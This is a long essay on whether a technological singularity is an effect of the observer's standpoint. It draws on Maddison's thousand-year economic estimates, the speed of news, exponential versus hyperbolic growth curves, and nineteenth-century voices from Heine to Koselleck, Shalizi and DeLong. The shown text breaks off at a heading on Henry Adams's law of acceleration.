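# Does every era see its own progress as a singularity? Accelerating change from a thousand years ago to 2026

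## The claim and the thousand-year comparison

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future time when technical progress, especially in machine intelligence, becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Some proponents expect it to happen within a few decades. Many critics argue that machines that intelligent will never exist, or that growth will level off first.

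A different kind of reply grants that change is speeding up and asks who would notice. On this view a singularity is an effect of where the observer stands. The world of 2026 would look like one to a person from 1026, yet nobody who lived in the thousand years between ever passed through it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, holds in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the event will always seem about to happen and will never come, and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, called up a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago for a similar purpose in 2025. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

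1. Judged by the standards and the pace of change of about the year 1000, the present looks like infinite progress achieved in zero time.
2. Some forty generations lived through that progress, and none of them lived through a leap of that size. Each grew up with most of it already in place and got used to the rest.
3. The leap therefore belongs to the comparison between two distant dates. It is not an event in anybody's life.
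4. The singularity that people of today expect is a comparison of the same kind, between the present and some distant state of the world.
5. Those who live through the coming change will therefore meet it in portions, as their ancestors did. Adaptation will keep up, whether by a person within a life, by a culture across generations or by a species through selection, and there will be no discontinuity, meaning a change too fast for them to adjust to as it happens.

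Step 1 is arithmetic, step 2 is history, and step 4 moves from the past to the future. Step 4 depends on how long the coming change takes. The change of the past thousand years was spread over forty generations, so each could absorb a portion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If a thousand years' worth of change happens in a month, nobody grows up with half of it already in place, and the reasoning of step 2 no longer applies.

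The argument also conflates two questions. The first is whether the pace of change has a special point, a date that differs in kind from the dates around it. The second is whether people living through that date would experience a break. The answers can differ, because people might live through such a date without noticing, or suffer a severe break during a century in which every long-run curve looks smooth.

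### A thousand years in figures

In *The World Economy*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2001) estimated population, income and life expectancy back to the beginning of the common era. The incomes are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries.

| | About 1000 | 1820 | 1998–99 | Change since 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 268 million | 1,041 million | 5,908 million | 22-fold |
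| Income per head | $435 | $667 | $5,709 | 13-fold |
| Life expectancy at birth | 24 years | 26 years | 66 years | 42 more years |

These figures understate the change up to 2026, because world population has since passed eight billion and life expectancy has reached the low seventies. Western Europe has better records for the years around 1500. Maddison puts its population at 25 million in 1000, 57 million in 1500 and 133 million in 1820. In England, life expectancy was about 24 years in the fourteenth century and almost 34 by the middle of the sixteenth. If world income per head grew steadily between 1000 and 1820, it was about $565 in 1500.

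The estimates for the year 1000 are uncertain. Maddison puts income per person at exactly $400 in Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the future United States alike, which looks like an assumption about bare subsistence rather than a measurement. Maddison describes the life expectancy of 24 as a rough inference, and it relies on fragments of Roman censuses from Egypt and on English tax records. Economic historians have since added more data. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, Maddison's original data set had 158 observations for the time before 1820 and its 2023 successor has close to 2,800, though no official statistics cover any economy's total output for the period before 1900. Even if the income estimate for 1000 were wrong by half, income would still have risen several-fold since then.

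The speed of news changed far more than income did. In ancient Rome and Egypt news travelled at about one mile per hour, and slightly slower between Venice and other Mediterranean cities, according to 1Cademy, a site of study notes that summarises the CORE Econ textbook. *Speed of Information Travel to London, 1798-1914* (2009) reproduces a table by the economic historian Gregory Clark of how long news took to reach London. Word of the Battle of the Nile took 62 days to travel 2,073 miles in 1798, or 1.4 miles per hour, and word of Trafalgar came at 2.7 miles per hour in 1805. By 1891 a report of an earthquake in Japan arrived within a day, at 246 miles per hour. The blog Memex extends the series to the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, when the first Twitter message in English appeared about seven minutes after the shaking began, and a Londoner who read it a minute later got the news at 38,250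 miles per hour.

Travel has sped up less than messages have. Until the telegraph, news crossed the Atlantic on the same ships as passengers, so its speed is a fair guide to how fast people travelled long distances. Kelly and Ó Gráda's *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* uses ships' logs to test the claim that technology at sea had been "more or less stagnant" for 300 years when iron steamships appeared. An airliner now flies from London to New York at about 500 miles per hour, several hundred times the old speed, while messages travel tens of thousands of times faster than they did.

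The size of the change also depends on where the traveller from 1000 lands. By Maddison's estimates, income per head in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, taken together, rose from $400 to $26,146, a factor of 65. In Africa it rose from $416 to $1,368, a factor of just over three.

If the change had been spread evenly over the thousand years, the change in any one generation would have been too small to call a leap. At 25 years to a generation, a thousand years is forty generations. Each would have had an income about 7 per cent higher than its parents', lived one year longer and seen the world's population grow by 8 per cent.

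The gains were spread very unevenly across generations. About thirty-three generations lived between 1000 and 1820, and on Maddison's figures each was roughly 1.3 per cent richer than the one before and could expect to live about three weeks longer. The seven generations since 1820 each gained about 35 per cent in income and five and a half years of life expectancy. Growth was fastest between 1950 and 1973, when world income per head rose by nearly 3 per cent a year, enough to double within a generation. It then slowed substantially. So the largest rise in world income per head that any generation saw was about a doubling, while the traveller from 1000 meets a thirteen-fold rise all at once.

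In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future, says daily life in 2019 felt much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010, and "hugely but not crazily" different from 1980. That fits step 2 well enough, though it is one person's impression of a rich country in a quiet period. Worldwide averages also hide the places where change was sudden.

### "Infinite progress in zero time"

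The phrase sounds like a flourish, but the "infinite" in it has an exact meaning. Ask how long the people of 1000 would have needed to reach the present if the world had kept to its old pace:

years needed at the old pace = total growth ÷ old growth rate

The total growth of a compounding quantity is the natural logarithm of the multiple by which it rose, which is 3.09 for the 22-fold rise in population and 2.57 for the 13-fold rise in income. World population had grown by about a sixth in the thousand years before 1000, or 0.015 per cent a year. At that rate, the 22-fold rise that the traveller from 1000 finds would have taken about 20,500 years instead of a thousand.

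World income per head grew by about 0.05 per cent a year between 1000 and 1820. At that rate, the rise from its level in 1000 to its level in 1998 would take about 4,900 years. But people in 1000 had not yet seen that growth, and Maddison estimates that income per head fell from $444 to $435 over the preceding millennium. If the true rate was slightly positive, the same rise would take 25,700 years at 0.01 per cent a year, or 257,000 years at 0.001 per cent. The time required grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, and at zero income would never reach the 1998 level.

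Progress comes out as infinite by this measure because it is divided by earlier growth, which was zero. The growth itself was thirteen-fold, which is not even very large. A rise of 1 per cent would also count as infinite progress if nothing had ever risen before. A person from a stationary world could not achieve any lasting growth by the methods they know.

The "zero time" comes from the traveller skipping the intervening years, so that all the change arrives at once. The forty generations who lived through the change had a thousand years for it, so none of them experienced an infinite rate of change.

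### The same journey a thousand years earlier

If distance in time alone produced the leap, every journey of a thousand years should produce it, including that of a person moved from the year 26 to 1026.

On Maddison's figures, the visitor would find a world with about 37 million more people, slightly lower incomes, and a life expectancy at birth that was still about 24 years. News would still travel only as fast as a horse or a sailing ship. In Western Europe they would mostly notice losses. Income per head had fallen from $450 to $400 with the collapse that followed the Roman Empire, and population had dropped to under 19 million around the year 600 before returning to its earlier level. China would impress them more. Between the eighth and thirteenth centuries, its farmers settled the wetlands south of the Yangtze and began growing quick-ripening rice, and income per head rose by a third.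 Much would be strange to the visitor anywhere, including religion and government, but they would not see infinite progress.

This is a problem for the claim that a singularity is merely a matter of standpoint. If two observers each look across a thousand years and only one sees a leap, the difference must lie in the millennia themselves. The comparison therefore shows that the pace of change rose enormously at some point after 1026. The standpoint argument still holds for experience, because people lived through the rise, whatever its shape, one generation at a time.

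Tim Urban imagines a series of such journeys in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), published on his illustrated blog Wait But Why. A man from 1750 comes to 2015, sees cars, recorded music and smartphones, and may die of shock. He then wants to shock someone else as badly by bringing them to 1750. A person from 1500 would be impressed but survive, so he has to go back to about 12,000 BC, before farming, to find someone who might die on seeing the cities, churches and ocean-going ships of 1750. That hunter-gatherer in turn would have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban calls the amount of progress needed to kill a visitor a "Die Progress Unit". The first unit took over 100,000 years, the next about 12,000, and the latest a couple of hundred.

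Nobody has measured such a unit, and Urban half means it as a joke, but it makes the test explicit by holding the size of the shock constant and letting the time vary. Urban also grants that someone standing on the steep part of the curve cannot see what lies to the right, so it "probably feels pretty normal" there. But in a later talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, with George Washington and Leonardo da Vinci now as the travellers, Urban took the shrinking units as a sign of "a not-very-normal time" and blamed a cognitive bias for people's reluctance to believe it. Both sides therefore agree that the present feels normal, but disagree about whether that feeling is evidence of anything.

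### Three meanings of "singularity"

Part of the difficulty is that writers use "singularity" to mean at least three things, often within one paragraph: a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date, a point past which prediction fails, and a break in lived experience.

The sense of "singularity" as an infinite quantity comes from mathematics. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches 0. In CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten calls this the literal sense and says he knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to grow this way.

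The earliest well-known use of the word for human history is in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The sentence is Ulam's summary, without quotation marks, and does not make clear which of the two men supplied the word. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the draft "was written in haste", so single words may not be reliable evidence of what was meant. Still, "appearance" leaves room for the view that the singularity depends on the observer's perspective. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes as close as one likes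 to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. Ulam may have used the term loosely, but if he intended the technical meaning, the image is closer to a failure of prediction than to an infinite quantity. The remark about human affairs not continuing points to a break in the way people live.

Vinge made the failure of prediction central to the Singularity. According to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about it in print in a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. His 1993 essay defines it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) traces the metaphor to the black hole, whose event horizon lets no light out, so nobody outside can see what happens within. Vinge thought the Singularity depended on superhuman minds, and read von Neumann as still thinking of "normal progress".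 Without such minds, Vinge thought, normal progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. A mind that designs better minds, on ever shorter time scales, would leave humans where animals now stand in relation to humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Something can fit one of the three meanings without fitting the others. Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, although nothing in the atmosphere becomes infinite. Plague killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, one of the most violent breaks in lived experience in history, but no curve went to infinity then either. The thousand-year comparison does show a failure of prediction, since nobody in 1026 could have foreseen 2026, and people did have to discard the models of that time. But the horizon of prediction receded as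 time passed. People in 1900 could foresee much more of 2026 than people in 1026 could, and each generation found the next few decades roughly foreseeable. The argument from standpoint rests on a guess that Vinge's horizon will also recede as people approach it, which would make it harmless.

Near the middle of the essay, Vinge admits that he would be more comfortable regarding these events "from one thousand years remove" than from twenty. He expected distance to make the singularity less unsettling, but the thousand-year comparison relies on distance to make progress look like a singularity at all.

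### A date that moves and a date that stays

Whether the singularity recedes like a horizon depends on the shape of the growth curve, and simple algebra can answer much of the question.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant at 0.693 divided by r. Felten's examples are a bank account earning 1 per cent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, which doubles in about 23. The curve keeps getting steeper but is finite on every date.

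Hyperbolic growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking:

x(t) = C / (T − t)

C is a constant that sets the scale, and T is a date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so it rises as the date approaches, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. With 200 years left, the quantity doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and infinitely many doublings occur before T. When someone fits such a curve to past data, T is the date at which the curve would become infinite if the trend continued.

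Observers on both curves can ask when the quantity will reach ten times its present value. On the exponential at 3 per cent, the wait is 2.303 ÷ 0.03, or about 77 years, from any starting date. For the hyperbola, we assume that T is the year 2100.

| Year of the observer | Exponential at 3%: tenfold by | Hyperbola: growth rate that year | Hyperbola: tenfold by | Hyperbola: infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
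| 1900 | 1977 | 0.5% | 2080 | 2100 |
| 2000 | 2077 | 1% | 2090 | 2100 |
| 2050 | 2127 | 2% | 2095 | 2100 |

Observers on the exponential always see enormous change about one lifetime ahead, however long they wait. The always-near argument is that an observer at any point on an accelerating curve will see a singularity just ahead. This is correct for exponential growth because, as a reader named Kevin Kenny commented on Felten's post, an exponential looks the same wherever you stand on it. Observers on the hyperbola, by contrast, all get the same date, 2100, because that date is a property of the curve. Each can calculate it from the current growth rate alone, as the present year plus one divided by the rate.

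The test for any claimed singularity is therefore to repeat the estimate from several points in the past. The singularity is an effect of standpoint if its date moves forward with the observer, but not if the date stays fixed. Taken at face value, Urban's shrinking units imply a fixed date. If every interval after 2015 were an eighth as long as the one before, which is roughly the ratio between his first two, the later intervals would add up to about 38 years, however many there were. This calculation is only an illustration, not a forecast, because it rests on three intervals and an invented unit.

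Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially for long. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, with population growing at 0.001 per cent a year, then 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Maddison's averages for population growth support Christiano over the period they cover, rising from 0.02 per cent a year in the first millennium to 0.17 from 1000 to 1820 and 0.98 after that. A constant percentage cannot describe the last two thousand years, so the always-near argument, in its pure exponential form, assumes the wrong curve.

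A simple hyperbola is not necessarily the right curve. One fitted to Maddison's world incomes for 1000 and 1820 reaches infinity near the year 3360. One fitted to those for 1820 and 1998 reaches it in about 2022, which has passed without infinite incomes. The predicted date moved more than a thousand years closer, rather than staying fixed or keeping a constant distance from the observer, because income accelerated after 1820 far more sharply than a curve of this kind allows.

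People can't easily settle the matter from inside a short stretch of history. On the hyperbola in the table, growth rises from 1 per cent in 2000 to only 1.1 per cent in 2010, a difference that an ordinary recession would hide. Karnofsky makes the same point with two charts of the world economy drawn from the same data. The one that begins in 1950 shows a steady line, while the one that begins in 5000 BC shows growth curving upwards until it is nearly vertical.

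Neither hyperbolic nor exponential growth can continue for ever. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so growth must fall below a hyperbolic curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Karnofsky reads an extrapolation to infinity as a forecast of the fastest growth possible before limits take effect. Exponential growth also reaches limits, but later. Karnofsky calculates that even at 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, which is more than one of today's economies for each atom in the galaxy. If the last step of the argument from standpoint means adaptation to faster and faster growth without end, it assumes something physically impossible.

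### Two endpoints and the path between them

The thousand-year comparison uses only two dates, so it misses what happened between them, and better figures would not fix that. On Maddison's numbers, Western Europe had 58 million people in 1300, fell to under 42 million, and recovered to 57 million by 1500. Comparing only 1300 and 1500 would show almost no change in population and miss the mass deaths in between.

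The path can also hide a jump forwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* looked for sudden gains in the speed of a short message across the Atlantic and expressed each as the number of years it would have taken at the previous rate of progress, the same division that produced "infinite progress" above. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, represents 2,085 years of progress, and its permanent successor in 1866 represents 1,335. AI Impacts acknowledges that the data are rough, and the totals are high largely because ships had been improving so slowly. The 1858 cable was also of little practical use, since it took more than sixteen hours to carry one message from Queen Victoria and failed within six weeks. Still, there was no intermediate stage between sending a letter by ship and sending a signal along a wire.

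On most other routes the change was more gradual. *Shrinking the World*, a study of how fast information moved between 1820 and 1870, found that dispatch times around the globe fell on average to about a third of their 1820 level by 1860, before the electric telegraph had taken over long-distance news. On most routes, those decades saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards. Merchants on these routes saw delays shrink year by year, while those in New York with business in London saw the delay vanish in the summer of 1866. Comparing the year 1000 with today doesn't show this difference, because in both cases news moved at walking pace then and is instant now.

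## The nineteenth century: who felt a break and who did not

Incomes and the speed of news rose sharply after 1820, which gives the nineteenth century a better claim to be a singularity than any earlier period. It is also recent enough that many dated accounts survive from people who did not know how things would turn out. Some of them believed they had crossed into a different world. Others, including the best economists in Britain, lived through the early decades believing that lasting growth was impossible.

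### Railways and the telegraph

Railways from Paris to Orléans and Rouen opened in the first days of May 1843. The German poet Heinrich Heine, who lived in exile in Paris and wrote for German newspapers, covered them in a letter dated 5 May, which Maison de Balzac's *The Railroad* quotes in Charles Godfrey Leland's translation. Heine called the railways a "providential event" that opened a new era in universal history, and thought "our generation may boast that it was present". He wrote that even the elementary ideas of space and time were tottering, because the railway had annihilated space and left only time. Orléans was now three and a half hours from Paris. Heine imagined the lines to Belgium and Germany finished, and wrote that he could already smell the German lindens and hear the North Sea at his door.

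In the letter, Heine describes a break in lived experience whose consequences he thought nobody could foresee or calculate. But he supposed that people must have felt the same before, when Europeans reached America, when the first guns were fired and when the first printed sheets appeared.

On 7 July, nine weeks into what had been called a new era in universal history, the satirical paper *Le Charivari* published a cartoon of a pleasure trip on the same line to Orléans. In it, a passenger in an open carriage complains about the rain. Some people had worried that the speed would suffocate them or that the tunnels would ruin their lungs, but the trains filled up anyway.

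In *Roundabout Papers*, the English novelist William Makepeace Thackeray (1860) remembered the coachman who used to take his half-crown, and wrote, "It was only yesterday; but what a gulph between now and then". He put stagecoaches, highwaymen, knights in armour, Roman legions and Druids in one old period. "Your railroad starts the new era", he wrote, though he allowed that gunpowder and printing had done something to modernise the world. He compared people who had lived before railways to Noah's family out of the Ark, and said there were fewer of them every year. He had once known a man who said he needed only £500 to build a flying machine. Thackeray thought somebody else would have to build it, but that it would only continue the change the railway had begun.

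This is very nearly the thousand-year comparison, made within a single life. But Thackeray was forty-nine and pretending to be ancient for comic effect. A few pages later he insists that all the opera dancers were beautiful under George IV and that those of his own day are dreary, while dismissing older men who praise still earlier dancers as "senile twaddlers". So part of the gulf was the usual distance between a middle-aged man and his youth. The young people around him felt no gulf, as we would expect from the argument from standpoint, because they had never seen the old world. Waterloo meant no more to them than Agincourt. Thackeray himself had adapted well enough to spend part of that day at a railway station, looking at passengers who had copies of his magazine.

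American newspapers reacted to the telegraph with even more excitement. Reason's *The Telegraph Was America's First Singularity* collects what they printed in 1844, when Samuel Morse opened his line between Washington and Baltimore. The *New York Herald* expected such lines to make the country's main cities "one vast metropolis". A radical Pittsburgh paper, *The Loco-Foco*, reprinted the *Herald*'s view that people were "in the midst of a revolution in society and government", and that the telegraph would do more to prevent disunion than the wisest government could, though the Civil War began seventeen years later.

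The fears of 1844 were more ordinary. The *Philadelphia Gazette* reported in June that a hidden telegraph linked stock traders in Philadelphia and New York. This was an optical signalling line that businessmen had paid for and used since 1840. A New Orleans paper called for the government to own the wires so that speculators could not. The writers thought they were living through a revolution, but they assumed that stock markets, elections and private companies would still exist afterwards.

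It is hard to judge how much quotations like these prove. *The Annihilation of Space* (Litvine, 2021) traces Heine's most striking phrase to Alexander Pope, who invented it in 1727 as an example of ridiculous exaggeration for a mock handbook on writing bad poetry. In Britain it stood for bad writing until at least the 1820s. Americans meanwhile began to use it seriously about steamboats, and in October 1838 the future prime minister Lord John Russell spoke in Liverpool of "this annihilation of time and space" without irony. By 1843 Heine was repeating a commonplace. Litvine argues that there is no hard evidence of how people in general experienced shrinking distances, and that even many quotations "barely scratch the surface". The quotations show that some educated people thought they were living through a break, but not how many did or whether the feeling lasted beyond the first few journeys.

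### The economists who ruled it out

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles* in 1817. These years cover most of what later generations called the Industrial Revolution. According to Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, all three were unaware of it and "were unanimous in dismissing the possibility" of such a thing. Ordinary people in England in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to hear that a more important one was under way at home.

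The economists had good reasons. Production needs labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. In what Wrigley calls an organic economy, almost every material came from plants or animals. Even ironworks and potteries, which used minerals, burned wood or charcoal for heat. More cloth therefore required more pasture, more iron required more woodland, and more people required more grain, all from the same limited land. As the economy grew, farmers would have to move on to poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each additional worker or pound of capital would produce less. Profits would fall, and growth would slow and then stop. Better techniques might delay this but could not prevent it. Ricardo attributed the limit to "the laws of nature", and Smith thought a country could acquire its "full complement of riches" and then advance no further. Wrigley (2003) finds the same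 tension in Malthus, who held that an unchecked population grows geometrically while the food supply can at best grow arithmetically.

All past experience supported them, but their argument stopped holding once coal supplied energy without taking up farmland or forest. Wrigley sees the real puzzle of the Industrial Revolution as why growth did not stop, as it always had before, rather than why it began.

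The economists also had very little growth to notice. In a standard work of 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by 0.52 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.61 per cent between 1800 and 1830. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts cut these figures to 0.17 and 0.52 per cent, largely because cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries, were a smaller part of the economy than earlier estimates assumed. On Crafts's figures, income per head rose by about 7 per cent in the forty years to 1800 and by 17 per cent in the next thirty. A bad harvest or a war could easily have hidden a change of that size.

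In an article on the economics site VoxEU, Wrigley defines the Industrial Revolution by growth that doubles output every half-century or less. At Crafts's growth rates, income per head would have taken about 400 years to double before 1800 and about 130 years afterwards. Maddison estimates that income per head in the United Kingdom rose by 0.26 per cent a year from 1700 to 1820 and by 1.26 per cent a year from 1820 to 1870, fast enough to double in about 55 years. Smith died in 1790 and Ricardo in 1823, before most of this faster growth.

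Contemporaries did notice the machines. Luddites were smashing textile machinery from 1811, and in 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles*, in which he granted that it could harm labourers. A weaver whose trade collapsed experienced a break, whatever happened to the national average. The economists completely failed to predict that these separate changes would add up to growth without a visible end, yet they did not experience a break themselves.

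### Koselleck's widening gap

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought that the experience of time changed in this period. His argument in *Futures Past* (Koselleck, 2004), a book of essays first published in German in 1979, relies on two terms. The "space of experience" is everything from the past that people can still draw on, including their own memories, their habits and whatever earlier generations and institutions have handed down. The "horizon of expectation" is everything they hope, fear, plan or calculate about the future. Koselleck explains the word "horizon" with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon. A listener looks the word up and finds that it is an apparent line between earth and sky "which retreats as one approaches it".

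Koselleck argues that for most of history, people's expectations came almost entirely from experience. Two centuries ago, peasants made up as much as 80 per cent of the population in many parts of Europe. They learned from their parents what to expect of weather, harvests and wars, and taught their children the same. New techniques appeared so slowly that people could adopt them without discarding what they already knew. Machiavelli could advise anyone who wished to foretell the future to look into the past.

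Earlier expectations that went beyond all experience were about the next world. During the eighteenth century, people began to hold such hopes for this one. Philosophers began to treat history as a long process of improvement by human beings themselves, and around 1800 Germans began to speak of "progress" in the singular, as one thing that was happening to everybody. Kant rejected the idea that things would always stay as they were. Past experience no longer counted as evidence against a better future, so people could now expect a future unlike the past.

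The French Revolution brought this gap between experience and expectation into everyday life. The publisher Friedrich Perthes observed that living grandfathers, fathers and sons came from three different worlds, those of 1750, 1789 and 1815. A contributor to a Schleswig journal wrote in 1793 that only "a fool or a zealot" could claim to know what the future held, because no earlier epoch was comparable. Industry then made the gap permanent. Nobody can work out the next invention from the previous ones, yet everyone comes to expect one, so expectation grows faster than experience.

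People were writing about acceleration before there were railways, as we would expect if Koselleck is right. At the end of the eighteenth century Wilhelm von Humboldt judged that the previous fifteen or twenty years had brought more change than a period twice as long at the century's start. Ernst Moritz Arndt wrote in 1807 that what had gone "at a steady pace is now at the gallop". In 1834 the critic Theodor Mundt, quoted in Schmitt Maass's *Dialektik der Bahnreise*, compared what journals did for ideas with what steam engines and railways did for goods, a year before Germany's first steam railway opened.

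By 1853 the historian Georg Gervinus thought that the movements of the century followed each other "in almost geometrical progression", half a century before Henry Adams formulated such a progression as a law. In 1884 Ludwig Büchner no longer found it astonishing that a century's progress came close to that of a thousand years in earlier times. So people were already making a form of the thousand-year comparison in the 1880s, when world income per head was less than a quarter of its 1998 level.

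None of these remarks implies a special date. A geometrical progression is exponential growth, and at a steady 1 per cent a year an observer late in the century would see changes twice as large as those at its beginning, just as Humboldt did. The earlier remarks have little to do with economic growth, which was close to zero in Germany in 1807. Arndt was writing about two decades of revolution and war. In Germany, the feeling of acceleration came before incomes accelerated, while in Britain incomes began to grow faster before the leading economists noticed.

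### Faster time before 1750

People talked of time speeding up long before the eighteenth century. Luther often said that the world would end in the coming year, or even the current one. He believed that God would shorten the last days for the sake of the chosen, and that the world was already hurrying towards those days, with almost a whole new century pressed into a single decade. Out of context, this could be read as a description of technological change. Robespierre used similar language in May 1793, when he told his listeners that they had a duty to hasten the Revolution.

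Koselleck compares Luther and Robespierre because they understood acceleration in opposite ways. Luther saw the compression of time as a sign from God that history was about to end, not as progress or as something people could cause. Robespierre saw acceleration as a human task that led to freedom and happiness in this world. *Technology, Accelerated History, and the Plurality of Historical Times* (Consolati, 2023) adds a distinction from Koselleck's later essays between the apocalypse, which believers expected, and technical acceleration, which passengers and factory workers experienced. Koselleck held that this experience became widespread only after the French and Industrial Revolutions.

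Most eras before 1750 had no notion of their own progress, which is strong evidence against the idea that every era sees its own progress as a singularity. Koselleck's best example is Albrecht Altdorfer's painting of Alexander the Great's victory over the Persians at Issus in 333 BC, finished in 1529. Altdorfer took the numbers of combatants from an ancient historian and wrote them on the armies' banners, but he left out the year, and most of his Persians look like the Turks who were besieging Vienna as he painted. He showed no sense of the eighteen centuries between the battle and his own time. When Friedrich Schlegel saw the picture almost three hundred years later, he admired it as a relic of the age of chivalry, which seemed more distant to him than Alexander's time had seemed to Altdorfer.

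The older evidence supports the weaker claim that people have often expected some kind of break, and that its date moves. A failed prophecy of the end did not discredit the next one. Believers took the error as a sign that the next forecast was more likely to come true, and since generations usually passed between disappointments, few people lived through two. Some dates also moved much further into the future. Nicholas of Cusa, in the fifteenth century, put the end at the beginning of the eighteenth. Luther's colleague Melanchthon expected the final epoch to begin to wane two thousand years after the birth of Christ, and a list of future popes that appeared in 1595 implied that the end would come in 1992 at the earliest. These dates receded like Khrushchev's horizon, but they were not based on any measured quantity, so we cannot infer from them whether a date extrapolated from data would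 move similarly.

Historians have reasons to doubt that the change was as clear-cut as Koselleck makes it. He admits that his picture of the unchanging peasant world is oversimplified, and that politicians, scholars and inventors had felt a gap between experience and expectation since the Renaissance. In the early seventeenth century, long before 1750, Francis Bacon made a secular forecast of acceleration. He expected inventions to come at shorter intervals once people looked for them methodically.

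Litvine also objects to Koselleck's method, seeing no valid way to get from what people felt to a theory of what modernity is. Litvine argues that faster transport need not make the world seem smaller to those who use it, and that nothing that reached different places at different times and to different degrees can be a "universal principle of experience". Besides quotations, Koselleck offers a count of over a hundred new German compounds of *Zeit*, the word for time, in Grimm's dictionary for the years 1770 to 1830, including *Zeitgeist*. But dictionaries draw on people who wrote, and in 1800 most Europeans farmed, so his thesis is well supported for educated Germans and much less so for German farmers.

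### Has the singularity already happened?

In the blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the close of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion". The post is a checklist of six items, all ticked.

| Shalizi's item | Sense of "singularity" that it meets |
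|---|---|
| Exponential but unpredictable growth of technology, which defeats long-term forecasts even by geniuses | Failure of prediction |
| A disorienting transformation of human life, from ecology to mentality and social organisation | Break in lived experience |
| Annihilation of the old constraints of space and time | Break in lived experience, for those who felt as Heine did |
| Embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines | Break in lived experience, if a willing embrace counts as one |
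| Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, namely markets and bureaucracies | Failure of prediction, if these systems count as superhuman minds |
| An implacable drive in those systems to expand | None by itself, though it brought a break to peoples whom they absorbed |

No item involves a quantity that becomes infinite. Exponential growth stays finite at any given time, and messages cannot travel faster than light. The forecasting item is the best supported, since Smith and Ricardo were geniuses and still got the long run wrong. The items about lived experience hold for some people but not others.

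Shalizi's most interesting examples are markets and bureaucracies, which already calculate on a scale no person can follow, although they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge's prediction horizon depends on minds greater than human ones. If such systems meet that condition, people have lived alongside Vinge's superhuman powers for more than a century and got used to them. Vinge could answer that a market does not design a better market within weeks. The comparison makes superhuman systems seem less strange, but it does not show that the next ones will develop as slowly.

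Shalizi's end date of 1918 is harder to defend. He gives no reason for it, and the growth figures do not support it, because world income per head rose faster between 1950 and 1973 than in any part of the nineteenth century. To explain why science fiction still puts the singularity in the future, he borrows Hegel's image of the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only when it is nearly over. This fits the economists but not Heine or Gervinus, who announced a new era while it was still going on.

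The economic historian Brad DeLong accepts the idea but places the real singularity between 1776 and 1914 in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He divides the history since 1750 into two stages, one up to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns into which the world is likely to grow. Before 1800, he argues, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a historian needed to look across perhaps 500 years to see it change. Afterwards economic change drove the rest of history. In the richest places only a small and shrinking share of people now farm, weave, dig or build, and those who do mostly control machines. DeLong also calls the transformation half-made, because only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year.

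In his 2022 book *Slouching Towards Utopia*, DeLong made 1870 the turning point, when industrial research laboratories, large corporations and cheap global transport came together. Maddison's world figures support this, with growth in income per head rising from 0.53 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870 to 1.30 per cent between 1870 and 1913. But in Britain, where industrialisation began, growth slowed from 1.26 to 1.01 per cent over the same periods. The world average sped up after 1870 because other countries, including Japan, were industrialising.

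## Henry Adams's law of acceleration, 1904–1909

A century before DeLong, the American historian Henry Adams considered 1870 a turning point because the dynamo came into use around then. Adams (1838–1918) was the grandson and great-grandson of presidents and wrote a celebrated history of the Jefferson and Madison administrations. Late in life he tried to turn the common remark that history was speeding up into a numerical law. His first attempt gave a constant doubling time and no special date, while his second gave a year in which human thought would reach its limit.

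### Coal power doubles every ten years

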